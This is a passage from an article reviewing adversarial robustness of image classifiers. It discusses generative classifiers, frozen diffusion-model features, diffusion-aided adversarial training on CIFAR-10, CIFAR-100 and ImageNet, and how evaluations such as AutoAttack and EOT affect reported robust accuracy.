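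The paper's explanation is that a discriminative network can stop learning once the shortcut gives the right answer on most training images, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. In its analysis of Gaussian data, generative classifiers also favoured low-variance features. This helps if the true cause of the label varies little within a class. But Ilyas and colleagues had shown that maximum likelihood gives extra weight to a low-variance feature even if a tiny perturbation can reverse it, so the same preference can make a classifier easier to attack. The paper itself cites evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to distribution shift.

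### Diffusion features and adversarial training

A diffusion model's internal features might be robust even when the classifier doesn't use the model's likelihoods. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, added noise to images, passed them through a frozen diffusion model and trained a small classifier on the activations, without adversarial training. The table gives the accuracy of two of these classifiers on CIFAR-10. APGD is one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

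| Classifier on frozen features | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 77% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention layer | 73% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all its attacks fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed accuracy under APGD, one of those attacks, on the same images with the same settings. The linear layer's results meet this condition, with 5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The attention layer's results do not, so either the two columns come from different tests or the random noise in the feature extraction disturbed the attack. When Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with EOT, robust accuracy dropped substantially. They then held the noise constant and found that the features were more robust to small perturbations than those of an ordinary network but still needed adversarial training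 to be competitive.

Huang and colleagues therefore used diffusion models to improve adversarial training. The established way is to have a diffusion model generate extra training images, which limits the tendency of adversarially trained networks to lose robustness on test images late in training. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 used between 1 million and 50 million generated images. They added a second term to the training loss:

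loss = adversarial training loss − λ · sim(g(h), h_D)

Here h is the classifier's internal representation of the attacked image, h_D is a frozen diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy version of the image, g is a small trainable network that converts between them, and sim is cosine similarity. The term trains the classifier to represent attacked images similarly to the diffusion model. Adding it improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even when training already used generated images.

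Unlike RDC, a network trained in this way classifies an image in one pass, with no randomness or optimisation at test time, so AutoAttack can test it directly on a full test set. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a newer diffusion purifier, estimates that RDC takes several hundred times as much computation per image as that purifier.

Huang and colleagues report that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training. The robust model in the 2024 study with human labellers was 73.7% accurate under attack on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which is within the sampling error of RDC's 75.67% on 512 images. Unlike attacks on RDC, attacks on the robust model did not have to pass through a random optimisation step.
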